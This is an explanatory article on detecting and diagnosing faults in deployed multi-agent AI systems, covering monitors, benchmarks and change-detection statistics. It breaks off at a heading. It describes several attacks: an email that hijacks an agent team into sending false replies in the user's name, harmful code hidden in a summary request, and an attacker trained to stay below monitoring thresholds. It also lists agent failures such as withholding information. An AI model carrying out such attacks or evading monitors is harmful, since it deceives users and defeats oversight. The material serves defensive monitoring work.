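# Detecting and diagnosing faults in deployed multi-agent AI systems

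## Teams of learning agents and what can go wrong in service

Fault diagnosis in multi-agent AI systems means establishing that a team of AI agents is misbehaving, when the trouble began, whether it is continuing and where it came from. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and uses learned behaviour to choose and carry out actions. A team is several agents that share an environment or a task, each with its own inputs. Two kinds of team are in use. In one, the agents learn together by trial and reward and exchange mostly numbers. In the other, each agent runs on a large language model and exchanges text with the others.

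### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning a program takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that measures how good the result was, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Training produces a policy: the learned rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together, so that the reward of each also depends on what the others do. Agent *i* learns the policy that makes its expected total reward as large as possible,

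$$J^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t^i\right],$$

where $r_t^i$ is the agent's reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ gives near rewards more weight than distant ones.

Many training methods add a second learned function, the critic $Q_i(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, which estimates how good the situation $s$ and the agents' joint action $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ are for agent $i$. The critic takes in the whole situation and every agent's action, but only training needs it. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains that in service each agent acts only on its local observations. The running system may therefore contain no part that takes in the whole team. The critic remains useful for diagnosis because it holds an estimate of how much one agent's action matters to another.

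A team of this kind began setting speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, on 8 March 2024. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 agents, one for each gantry over the road. Every 30 seconds, each agent picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. It bases this choice on the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor, the same two readings from the next agent upstream, and the limit its downstream neighbour intends to post. The reward penalises high limits in congested traffic, favours a gradual slowing ahead of a queue, and favours high limits when the road is clear. The researchers trained eight agents in a traffic simulator, then gave the single policy they learned to all 67. Hand-written safety guards correct any output that breaks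 the road authority's rules.

The agents made about 34 million decisions in their first six months, and CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million in the first year. The developers' preliminary estimate was that the crash rate fell 26 percent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports a 14 percent drop, from 18.4 to 15.8 crashes a month while the speed-limit system was active. Both figures come from before-and-after comparisons, which cannot fully separate the agents' effect from other changes on the road.

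The deployment on Interstate 24 is unusual. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists the gap between simulator and road among the problems that still hold back deployment in transport. For reinforcement learning in general, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that many papers labeled "real-world" report only results from simulators or historical data. When reinforcement learning does run in production, it controls a narrow component and the older system around it stays in place. On Interstate 24, for example, existing traffic software checks every proposed limit before a driver sees it. Warehouse robots are a common example in this literature, but the evidence for them can also be weaker than it sounds. MIT News' *AI system keeps warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* (March 2026) reports 25 percent more packages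 per robot from a partly learned coordination method, but only in simulation, and calls the system "still far away from real-world deployment".

### Teams of language-model agents

A language model on its own turns text into text and keeps nothing between calls. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with reasoning, memory, planning and tool use built around it. At each step, the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant information from its memory, reasons about both, drafts a plan and picks an action from it. The action is usually a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The agent stores the result in memory and uses it in the next step.

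Agents in a team take different roles and pass each other messages. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) analysed 138 conference talks given by practitioners between September 2024 and September 2025. They found teams arranged as a supervisor over specialists, a coordinator that hands tasks to executors, or a looser "swarm". Practitioners also described starting with very few agents and adding one only when it brought a measurable gain, partly to avoid coordination failures. Such talks show which designs recur in industry, but they are a poor guide to how many companies use them.

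Language-model agents are in service in much greater variety than learned controllers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 development teams. Most of the systems had limited autonomy. Of the 60 for which builders answered the question, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows whose sequence a person had fixed in advance. It is harder to tell how many of the systems are teams of agents. Fifty-nine percent combined several models, but that figure is based on only 22 systems, and a single agent can call several models.

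Clearer evidence of teams comes from products. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives three as its best public examples: Kimi Agent Swarm, in which a trained orchestrator directs other agents, OpenAI's Codex, which runs software agents in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Code, in which an agent can hand work to sub-agents. The survey uses company documentation as evidence of the shape and scale of these deployments, but not of how the models learned. Yang, Santus and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, describe a rapid move from prototypes to production in software engineering, scientific discovery and finance. For household devices, vehicles and factory equipment, the published record is still mostly research. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (2026) found 45 studies, 29 of which included tests on physical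 hardware, though such tests fall short of daily service.

Investigators have different material to work with for the two kinds of team. For both, the basic record is a trace, which lists in order what the agents received, produced and did during a run. On Interstate 24, a trace is a table of sensor readings and speed limits. Zhang and colleagues published one for a morning rush hour, complete enough for others to reproduce each control action. For a language-model team, a trace is a sequence of instructions, messages, tool calls and results, which a person can read. But the operator of a language-model team often has only the trace. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, whose inner workings are available only to the provider. The owner of a reinforcement-learning team can usually inspect its policies as well and, if someone kept it, its critic.

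### Why a team is harder to diagnose than one agent

Agents in a team are part of each other's environment, so a fault at one can change what the others do. The rules of the Interstate 24 system show how. Suppose one gantry's sensor breaks and reports 25 miles per hour while traffic flows freely at 70, and the agent there posts a limit of 30. One guard compares posted limits with traffic speed, but it uses the same broken reading and allows the 30. Another rule forbids a drop of more than 10 miles per hour between neighbouring signs, so the software removes every choice above 40 from the next agent upstream, above 50 from the one behind it, and above 60 from the one behind that. Four gantries now slow down free-flowing traffic, although three of them have working sensors and agents that behave as designed.

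Language-model teams pass errors on in a similar way, though no fixed rule limits how far they spread. Qi and colleagues describe how an invented fact, a message sent to the wrong agent or a mistaken tool call can travel through successive rounds of messages until its consequences hide the original error. Sometimes no single agent is at fault. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, point to failures in how the team divided up the task, before any agent started work.

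The order in which agents show symptoms can also mislead, because an agent that is very sensitive to its neighbours may cross an alarm threshold before the agent that disturbed it. Shefin and colleagues' evidence for this comes from simulated games with three to five agents, but the same thing could happen in any system where a weak disturbance at the source causes a strong reaction downstream.

A team's average score can look healthy even when one agent has failed. Zhang and colleagues report how often the agents' choices reached the road without correction by a guard. For the 27 eastbound gantries with the standard maximum of 70 miles per hour, the rush-hour average was 86.5 percent, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 4.5 points. If one of those 27 agents failed so badly that the guards overrode everything it did, the average would drop by about 3.2 points. This is less than the ordinary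 daily variation, so an operator who watched only the average could easily miss the failure.

Shefin and colleagues tested team reward more directly. They forced one agent to take a harmful action either when the critic indicated that the agent had a strong and growing influence on a teammate or when that influence was weak, then checked which measurements distinguished the two cases. The loss of team reward identified the high-influence moment in 48 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the game and the training method, compared with 50 percent by chance. The length of time the teammate's policy stayed unstable identified it in 55 to 82 percent. In the combat game StarCraft II, the second measure's advantage was only about seven percentage points, so the results support monitoring individual agents but not relying on any single measure of them.

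Finally, any baseline, the record of normal behaviour against which an operator measures deviations, can go out of date without a fault, because behaviour can change for legitimate reasons. The Interstate 24 developers had issued 16 software releases by December 2024, some of which refined the speed-limit algorithm. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describes hardware that wears, situations that no simulator contained and goals that shift after launch. If agents keep learning in response, their normal behaviour changes too. In language-model teams the change often comes from outside. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model from the provider can break a working system, and that some developers therefore keep the old model running beside the new one. Some of the teams in Su and colleagues' talks also create agents or reassign roles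 during a task.

### Four questions for the operator

The operator of a misbehaving team needs to find out whether something is wrong, when it began, whether it is continuing, and where it started. Current practice does not always separate these questions. Wang and colleagues divide the operation of agent systems into monitoring, anomaly detection, root-cause localisation and resolution, with no separate stage for determining when a fault began or how long it lasts.

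An unusual number is not always a sign of a fault. Guards on Interstate 24 corrected almost 19 percent of decisions across all westbound gantries, but most of the corrections came from six gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. All agents run the same policy, so in light traffic these six keep choosing 70 and a guard keeps lowering it. Without them, the share of corrections falls below 2 percent. Faults in language-model teams can also be easy to miss. Wang and colleagues note that a team can finish its task without any visible trouble and still deliver a program full of bugs. A useful baseline also requires reliable instruments. Drawing on experience from the same highway, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) recommends checking the sensors and data feeds before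 collecting the baseline.

A detector can report a change in behaviour (the alarm time) long after the change happened (the onset). One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues runs an agent for insurance approvals and learns of its mistakes through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Everything the agents produced between onset and alarm is suspect. An operator who assumes the fault began at the alarm will leave that work unchecked, and may restore the agents from a saved state that already contains the fault.

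An alarm may stop because the fault has ended or because a safety guard is masking it. Repairing the agent that failed first may not end the fault if a teammate still has a false statement from that agent in its memory. An operator who assumes that the fault ended when the alarm stopped may put a team back to work while it is still faulty.

*Where did it start?* With the broken highway sensor, an operator who responds to the upstream gantries could replace three agents, appearing to act decisively each time, while drivers kept braking for a queue that does not exist. Shutting everything down avoids having to choose which agent to replace, but it removes the useful warnings along with the false ones. A safe response depends on the answers to all four questions, and an alarm provides at most the first.

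### Three delivery robots

We can work through these questions numerically with an invented example. Three delivery robots, A, B and C, share a building. Every second, each robot reports an anomaly score, which measures how far its behaviour departs from its baseline. While a robot is healthy, its score varies randomly around a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

At second 100, A's position sensor starts to drift slightly, and A's mean score rises by 0.5. B follows A closely and has to correct for every small error in A's path, so B's mean score is 2 higher from second 102 on. The random variation around the means stays the same, and C is unaffected. The operator sees only the three streams of scores.

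## What counts as an anomaly, and how detectors look for it

Suppose the operator of the three delivery robots sets an alarm to sound whenever a score exceeds 1.645. A healthy robot crosses that level in 5 percent of seconds. From second 102 on, B crosses it in about 64 percent of seconds, A in about 13 percent, and C still in 5 percent. B is the most unusual robot even though it behaves as its designers intended, while A, which has the faulty sensor, looks almost normal. Whether either robot does any damage depends on factors the scores don't measure, such as whether someone is standing in the corridor.

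### Unusual, in breach or harmful

People may call behaviour anomalous because it is unusual (it departs from a baseline), because it breaches a specification (the designers' rules, roles and task instructions), or because it is harmful (it causes damage or makes the task fail). From here on, "anomaly" means behaviour that is unusual or in breach of a specification. Harm needs a separate judgement because it depends on consequences that may appear much later or may not show in the trace.

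Detectors can flag behaviour that is rare but correct. A delivery robot may need to brake hard for a person stepping out of a lift only twice a year, so a baseline from ordinary weeks will give the stop a high anomaly score. In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when designing a monitor for teams of language-model agents. They considered treating every sequence of steps outside the predicted normal ones as a possible attack, but expected too many false alarms. Instead, their monitor drafts a list of abnormal behaviours from each agent's abilities and permissions, and security experts correct the list.

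An unsafe habit can be so common that it becomes part of the baseline. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how often agents checked their work and reached the wrong verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, this happened in 94 percent of failed runs and 50 percent of successful ones. The figures were 83 and 43 percent for Kimi K2, and 66 and 14 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, so the error does not always make a run fail. A detector that learned normal behaviour from the successful GPT-OSS runs would classify the error as normal, because half of its examples would contain it. An independent test of each result would expose the error however common it was.

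A whole team can also drift together. Suppose a detector scores each agent by how far its behaviour $x_i$ lies from the average of the $n$ agents in the team. If everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount $d$, the score stays exactly as it was:

$$(x_i + d) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j + d) \;=\; x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j.$$

The operator needs a stored baseline or a specification to notice when the agents' behavior shifts together. One likely cause is a new version of the underlying model, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes. Agents can also influence one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents estimated probabilities as a team and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A detector that looked for outliers would have flagged the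 agent with the right answer.

Finally, agents may each look normal alone but be abnormal in combination. For example, two robots may often meet at a narrow doorway, where one goes and the other waits, and each goes first on half of the occasions. If their signalling fails, both might go on half of the occasions and both wait on the rest. Each robot still goes half the time, so a monitor on either robot alone detects nothing unusual, and only a record of the two together reveals the fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions among controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking components cannot replace checking the system.

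### Failure categories for language-model teams

The specification of a language-model team is often a few paragraphs of instructions, which leave much unsaid. A list of typical failures helps to fill the gap. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks, with the help of six expert annotators. The result is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories:

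- **System design issues** include disobeying the task or the assigned role, repeating steps and losing the history of the conversation.
- **Inter-agent misalignment** covers agents that restart a conversation, fail to ask for clarification, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore a teammate's input, or act against their own stated reasoning.
- **Task verification** covers teams that stop too early, and teams that check the result incompletely or wrongly.

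Most of these modes are violations of the designers' requirements, written or unwritten. A MAST label records what the agents did regardless of the outcome, so wrong verification can appear in successful runs. A language model labelled the 1,642 traces in the published collection. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites the original validation, in which the model's labels were 94 percent accurate against experts' labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

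Some failures do not fit the list well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* found no single MAST mode for what happened in another of the forecasting teams, where agents seeking consensus settled near a midpoint. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations and keep their own private records. Step repetition, lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart there because those modes assume a shared process. It is also less clear what counts as a breach, since the same act can serve one party loyally and fail another.

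Comparing failure counts between teams of agents can also be misleading. *Ask Your Advisor* notes that several of the inter-agent failure modes can occur only if agents communicate. A team that exchanges fewer messages may therefore show fewer of these failures without being more reliable.

### Predicting a teammate's next action

When a team is trained by reinforcement learning, its finished policies provide a baseline of normal behavior, so nobody has to write one down. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) uses this baseline in a detector that the agents run themselves. After training, each agent *i* gets a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step, for each teammate *j*. The network predicts a probability for every action that *j* might take next, based on what *i* has observed so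 far.

When *j* acts, agent *i* compares the probability of the chosen action with that of the likeliest one. It averages the logarithm of this ratio over the last $w$ steps:

$$c_t^{ij} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\log\frac{p_l^{ij}(a_l^j)}{\max_a p_l^{ij}(a)}.$$

Here $p_l^{ij}(a)$ is the probability that agent *i* assigned to *j* taking action $a$ at step $l$, and $a_l^j$ is the action *j* took. During the first $w$ steps, the average covers only the steps so far. The score is 0 if *j* always takes the most likely action and falls as its actions become more surprising. Agent *i* treats *j* as compromised when the score drops below a preset threshold.

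Dividing by the most likely action's probability makes an unexpected action count for less when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the predictor gives "turn left" a probability of 0.8 and "stop" 0.05, and the teammate stops. That step contributes log(0.05/0.8), or about −2.8. If the most likely action had a probability of 0.3 and the action taken had 0.2, the step would contribute only about −0.4. Averaging over several steps helps prevent false alarms from rare but correct manoeuvres. With a window of ten steps and a threshold of −1, four steps of −2.8 trigger the alarm but three do not, provided the teammate takes the most likely action in the remaining steps.

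Kazari and colleagues tested the detector in simulated games with teams of three to ten agents. In each game, an attacker either took over one agent's actions or fed it false observations. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case as more abnormal than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For single one-second readings of the delivery robots, AUROC would be 0.92 for B and 0.64 for A. When the attacker controlled the agent's actions, AUROC ranged from 0.98 to 1. With false observations, it was between 0.96 and 1 in three of the four scenarios and 0.87 in the fourth, a game where five agents collect food on a grid. These attacks are designed to ruin the team's performance, so they may leave a stronger signal than a slowly drifting sensor would.

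Kazari and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the detector and tries to stay below the alarm. They trained this attacker by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$-R_t + \sum_{i\neq v}\lambda_i z_t^i,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward, $v$ is the compromised agent, and $z_t^i$ is the log ratio that observer *i* computes at step *t*. The weights $\lambda_i$ rise when the attacker's average behaviour becomes too surprising and fall when it has room to spare. The best solution puts an upper limit on the damage that any attacker can do while its expected score stays above every observer's threshold. For an operator, this is an estimate of how much harm can hide in behaviour that looks normal. The limit is only as good as the training, though: if a stronger attack exists and the training misses it, the estimate will be too low.

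The detector reacts only to a teammate's actions, so it cannot distinguish a corrupted policy from a broken sensor. It also scales poorly to large teams, because the number of predictors grows with the square of the number of agents. If each of the 67 agents on Interstate 24 monitored all the others, the team would need 4,422 predictors.

Two years later, *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) extended the approach to continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which cannot be listed one by one. In this version, the network predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, and the detector uses its density. Both versions need only what the observing agent can perceive, whereas curvature-based detection, which searches for the first faulty agent, needs the critic.

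### Learned models of a whole run

Detectors for language-model agents usually begin by turning the trace into numbers, because these agents do not choose from a short list of actions. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model and every use of a tool. It then represents the run as two sequences. The first contains operating figures for each agent's turn, such as its duration, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and the number of tool calls. The second contains vectors that capture the meaning of what the agents wrote.

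Each sequence goes into its own autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. Training on logged runs minimises the reconstruction error

$$\ell = d(X', X),$$

where $X$ is the original sequence, $X'$ the rebuilt one, and $d$ a measure of the distance between them. The network becomes good at rebuilding the patterns it met in training and bad at rebuilding others, so a large error serves as an anomaly score. A summarising agent that normally takes four seconds and suddenly takes sixty, for example, should produce a large error. A third autoencoder works on the codes of the other two, to catch runs in which the text and the operating figures do not fit together.

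The detector can catch only faults that affect these features. Solomon and colleagues expect the operating figures to reveal repeated steps and premature stops, and the text vectors to reveal agents that disobey instructions or stray from the task. They acknowledge that the system does not directly model failures to ask for clarification or to verify the result properly. For example, an agent can approve a wrong answer in the usual time and wording. The autoencoder will also miss unsafe behavior that appears throughout its training logs.

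After an alarm, a language-model agent reads the suspicious log and assigns a type of failure. It can also label the log "benign", which lets it withdraw some false alarms. Another agent then tries to identify where the problem began. Solomon and colleagues evaluated the system on seven applications, with failures that included invented facts, poisoned memory and malicious instructions planted in the input.

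### Graphs of who messages whom

A detector can also represent the team as a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages or tool calls as arrows between them. He and colleagues' SentinelAgent uses one graph of every interaction the design allows and another that records interactions during the run. The monitor checks each point (has an agent used a tool outside its role?) and each arrow (does a message contain planted instructions?). It also compares whole paths with a library of known attack patterns, because a series of individually harmless steps can do harm.

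The email assistant in He et al. shows why the monitor needs all these checks. Its classifier passes some incoming emails to a responder, which writes and sends a reply. An attacker can write an email that leads the classifier to choose this route and the responder to send false information in the user's name. The attack follows the same path through the graph as an ordinary automatic reply, so the monitor has to detect it from the instructions in the email, the content of the reply or an unauthorised recipient. If a path looks suspicious but every step on it seems normal, the monitor rechecks the steps with stricter settings and then refers the case to a person.

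The monitor detected both attacks on the email assistant. It also detected an attack that hid harmful code in a summary request to Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team. He et al. built the email traces for the evaluation themselves. These few cases show that the design can work on attacks of a known form, but we can't estimate from them how many attacks it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise in daily use. Once a problem is confirmed, He et al. suggest resetting the agent, filtering its messages or changing its links to other agents.

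G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples instead of a library of attacks. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a graph neural network that looks for compromised agents. The network combines each agent's features with those of its neighbours, so its output for an agent also depends on the messages around it. In their version, each agent carries a numerical summary of its instructions, and an arrow from one agent to the next carries a summary of the text that passed between them and the time the call took.

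### Language models as judges

A detector can also give the trace to a language model, called a judge, and ask whether something went wrong. SentinelAgent does this for its checks on meaning, and MAST's labels come from a judge. In a zero-shot test, the judge receives a description of the team and definitions of the failures; a few-shot test adds some labelled examples. Ma and colleagues restricted the judge to answering "yes" or "no" and used how strongly it favoured "yes" as the anomaly score.

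The judge's reliability depends on the question. *Ask Your Advisor* reports 87.5 percent exact agreement on the main MAST mode of failed runs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,118 records from developers' real sessions with coding agents. Most of these sessions involve a person working with one agent rather than a team of agents, but the questions are similar. The judge matched labels that two researchers had settled between them 82 percent of the time on average, 72 percent on the cause of a problem, and 64 percent on the severity of the damage. The researchers had initially agreed with each other on 65 percent of causes and 71 percent of severity ratings. The severity result is a reason not to leave the assessment of harm to a judge.

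### Twenty-five detectors on the same traces

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own team of agents and its own faults. Ma and colleagues built their benchmark, released in September 2026, to test many detectors on the same traces. The tasks are text-based escape rooms. An observer picks the real clue from among fakes. A clue solver works out a number from a maths problem or a piece of code. An item manager adds that number to the reading on an instrument such as a thermometer, converting units if necessary. In the hardest rooms, a planner must also find a workable order for four puzzles, because solving one can permanently lock another.

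Ma and colleagues generate the correct answers together with the rooms, so a program can label every step without a human or a language model. They ran 200 rooms with five language models, with and without tools for converting units, and repeated the runs for four of the models at several randomness settings. The resulting 5,200 traces cost about $394. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent of its rooms and GPT-4.1 solved 17 percent. Many of the failures fell outside MAST, and Ma and colleagues added categories for an individual agent's lack of ability and for errors inherited from earlier steps. Reasoning mistakes and inherited errors were the most common kinds for all five models.

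For the comparison of detectors, they used 17,180 steps, of which 19.7 percent were wrong. The 25 methods differ mainly in what they could learn from:

| What the detector learned from | Detectors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled steps | Three standard outlier methods | 0.38–0.54 |
| A description of the task only | Gemma 4 as zero-shot judge, four sizes | 0.54–0.60 |
| Normal steps only | Six methods, the best of them a graph autoencoder | 0.42–0.70 |
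| Six labelled examples in the prompt | Gemma 4 as few-shot judge, four sizes | 0.57–0.63 |
| Labels for 5 percent of anomalies | Four methods, including G-Safeguard (0.80) | 0.52–0.80 |
| Labels for all training steps | Four methods, including G-Safeguard (0.83) and XGBoost (0.88) | 0.80–0.88 |

The best method was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is not designed specifically for agent teams. Having labeled training data affected performance more than the detector's design did. The best fully supervised method outscored the best unsupervised one by about 0.28, compared with about 0.20 in an earlier benchmark on ordinary tabular data.

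This benchmark labels steps as wrong when they breach the task, and such steps need not be unusual. Between 27 and 39 percent of the required tool calls failed, depending on the model. An outlier method that looks for steps with few similar neighbours scored 0.38, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate wrong steps as more typical than right ones. A plain autoencoder, trained on features much like those in LumiMAS, scored 0.51. Ma and colleagues did not test LumiMAS itself, which also models the order of events.

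These scores may not hold for other judges or tasks. The largest judge had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have, so a stronger judge may score above 0.60. It would also need more computing resources, and the judges tested already needed roughly a hundred times as many as conventional detectors. The score of 0.88 may be too optimistic for a new task, because Ma and colleagues split the steps at random into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, so steps from the same run could end up in both sets.

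Detection performance also depended on the model behind the agents. For a few-shot judge based on the largest Gemma 4, AUROC differed by almost 0.38 between the easiest and the hardest model's traces. A detector that had worked well could therefore get worse when a provider updates the agents' model. The performance of methods trained on labels varied much less.

Ma and colleagues call a wrong step silent if the team still solved the puzzle and loud if it did not. Between 7.7 and 30.4 percent of wrong steps were silent, depending on the model. The planner's errors were always silent, because a bad choice of order does not prevent the team from solving the current puzzle, but they can still do harm by making a later puzzle impossible. They were also the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.51.

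Once Ma and colleagues had set aside simple formatting errors, loud errors were often harder to find than silent ones for detectors without labelled anomalies. A step can ruin the puzzle and still look plausible. Conventional detectors with labels found loud errors more reliably, and the fully supervised ones reached 0.80 to 0.88 on them.

Detection also depends on where an error falls in a chain. When several steps of a puzzle went wrong, detectors found the first error up to 4 percentage points less often than they found errors in the same kinds of step generally. Supervised methods did 12 points better than their usual rate on errors in the middle of a chain. XGBoost found 38 percent of first errors, 65 percent of middle ones and 67 percent of last ones, but most of that spread comes from the kinds of step that tend to occupy each position. A detector may therefore alert the operator to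 a later error but miss the earlier one that led to it.

### When almost every step is normal

About one step in five was wrong in the benchmark. In a working system, the proportion may be far smaller, and this changes what an alarm is worth. Imagine a team that takes 10,000 steps a day, of which 10 are anomalous. Its detector catches 80 percent of anomalies and wrongly flags 5 percent of normal steps. On an average day it raises 0.80 × 10 = 8 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

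$$\frac{8}{8 + 499.5} \approx 0.016,$$

or about 1 in 63. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, a day's alarms take 42 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one normal step in a thousand.

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares one anomalous case with one normal case and ignores how many there are of each. Ma and colleagues set XGBoost's threshold so that it flagged as many steps as were really wrong, and about 59 percent of those flags were correct, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of around 10 percent. With the same error rates on the imaginary team's 10,000 steps, XGBoost would find six of the ten anomalies and raise about 1,000 false alarms. An operator could not set the threshold this way on a deployed system, because nobody knows in advance how many steps will be wrong.

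A fast detector can pass its alarms to a slower check, such as the classification agent in LumiMAS or the human reviewer behind SentinelAgent. The slower check handles about 500 steps a day instead of 10,000, but it cannot recover the two anomalies that the detector missed. The operator can also wait for repeated alarms. If false alarms on successive steps were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 500 a day to about 25. In practice, false alarms often cluster because neighbouring steps share context, so the reduction would be smaller. Waiting also delays detection and misses any fault that lasts for a single step.

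## When the fault began and when the alarm sounded

A detector that judges one score at a time is of little use for robot A, because most of the robot's readings look ordinary on their own. A hundred readings together look abnormal, because they average about 0.5, while a healthy robot's average about 0. Change detection is the branch of statistics that adds up such evidence as it arrives, so that an operator learns of a change soon after it happens.

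Detection delay and mean time between false alarms measure how well a detector works. The detection delay is $T - \nu$, where $T$ is the time of the alarm and $\nu$ is the time the fault began. The mean time between false alarms is the average time a healthy robot runs before the detector raises an alarm, assuming the operator restarts the detector after every alarm. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay.

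### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard test in 1954, for quality control in factories. Suppose a fault raises a robot's mean score from 0 to $\delta$ and leaves the standard deviation at 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of a reading $x$ from a faulty robot, divided by its probability from a healthy one, has the logarithm

$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \delta\left(x - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

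A reading above $\delta/2$ is evidence of a fault, and a reading below it is evidence against one. If the readings are independent, their log-likelihood ratios add up.

The operator doesn't know the onset, so the test tries every possible starting second and keeps the one that gives the largest total. Dividing by the constant $\delta$ and writing $k$ for $\delta/2$ gives

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ \max_{\nu \le t}\sum_{i=\nu}^{t}(x_i - k)\right).$$

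There is no need to try all the starting points again each second. The best total ending now is either the best total ending one second ago with $x_t - k$ added, or zero if that would be negative. This gives Page's rule:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad \text{with an alarm when } S_t > h.$$

For the delivery robots, let $k = 0.25$, which suits a shift of 0.5, and $h = 10$. Suppose B's sum is 0 when its behaviour changes at second 102, and its next seven scores are 1.6, 2.3, 0.9, 2.8, 1.2, 2.2 and 2.4. The sum climbs to 1.35, 3.40, 4.05, 6.60, 7.55, 9.50 and 11.65, passing $h$ and sounding the alarm at second 108. A healthy robot could easily produce any one of these scores, but it would very rarely produce seven like them in a row.

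### The robots' alarm times

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before an alarm. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a sum that starts at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta b} + 2\Delta b - 1}{2\Delta^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166,$$

where $\Delta$ is the robot's mean score minus $k$. The 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.

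A healthy robot has $\Delta = -0.25$. With $h = 10$, the formula gives an average time to an alarm of 2,074 seconds, or one false alarm about every 35 minutes. The average is 37 seconds for A, where $\Delta$ is 0.25, and 6 seconds for B, where $\Delta$ is 1.75. B's alarm therefore sounds near second 108 and A's near second 137, although A failed first.

Raising $h$ to 17.4 cuts false alarms to about one a day for each robot. It also lengthens B's delay to 10 seconds and A's to 66, so B's alarm sounds near second 112 and A's near second 166. The gap between the alarms grows from 29 seconds to 54, because each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about 18 seconds to A's delay and less than 3 to B's. Raising the threshold to be more certain of each alarm therefore also gives an operator more time to act on the wrong robot.

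| Test | Mean time between false alarms, per robot | B's delay | A's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score above 3.30 | 35 minutes | 10 s | 391 s |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 10 | 35 minutes | 6 s | 37 s |
| Cumulative sum, k = 1, h = 3 | 35 minutes | 4 s | 119 s |
| Cumulative sum, k = 0.25, h = 17.4 | 24 hours | 10 s | 66 s |

The first row shows the benefit of adding up the evidence, since a threshold on single scores with the same rate of false alarms would take six and a half minutes to catch A. The third row is a test built for a shift of 2, like B's. It catches B slightly sooner but takes three times as long to catch A, so the choice of $k$ determines which faults the test catches quickly.

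These delays are averages, and A's varies considerably between occasions. A healthy robot's sum also tends to be slightly above zero, which would shorten A's delay by a few seconds. A gradual fault would lengthen the delay. If A's mean score rose from 0 to 0.5 over 50 seconds, it would be below $k$ for the first 25 seconds, and during that time the readings would add nothing to the sum on average.

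### What makes the test optimal

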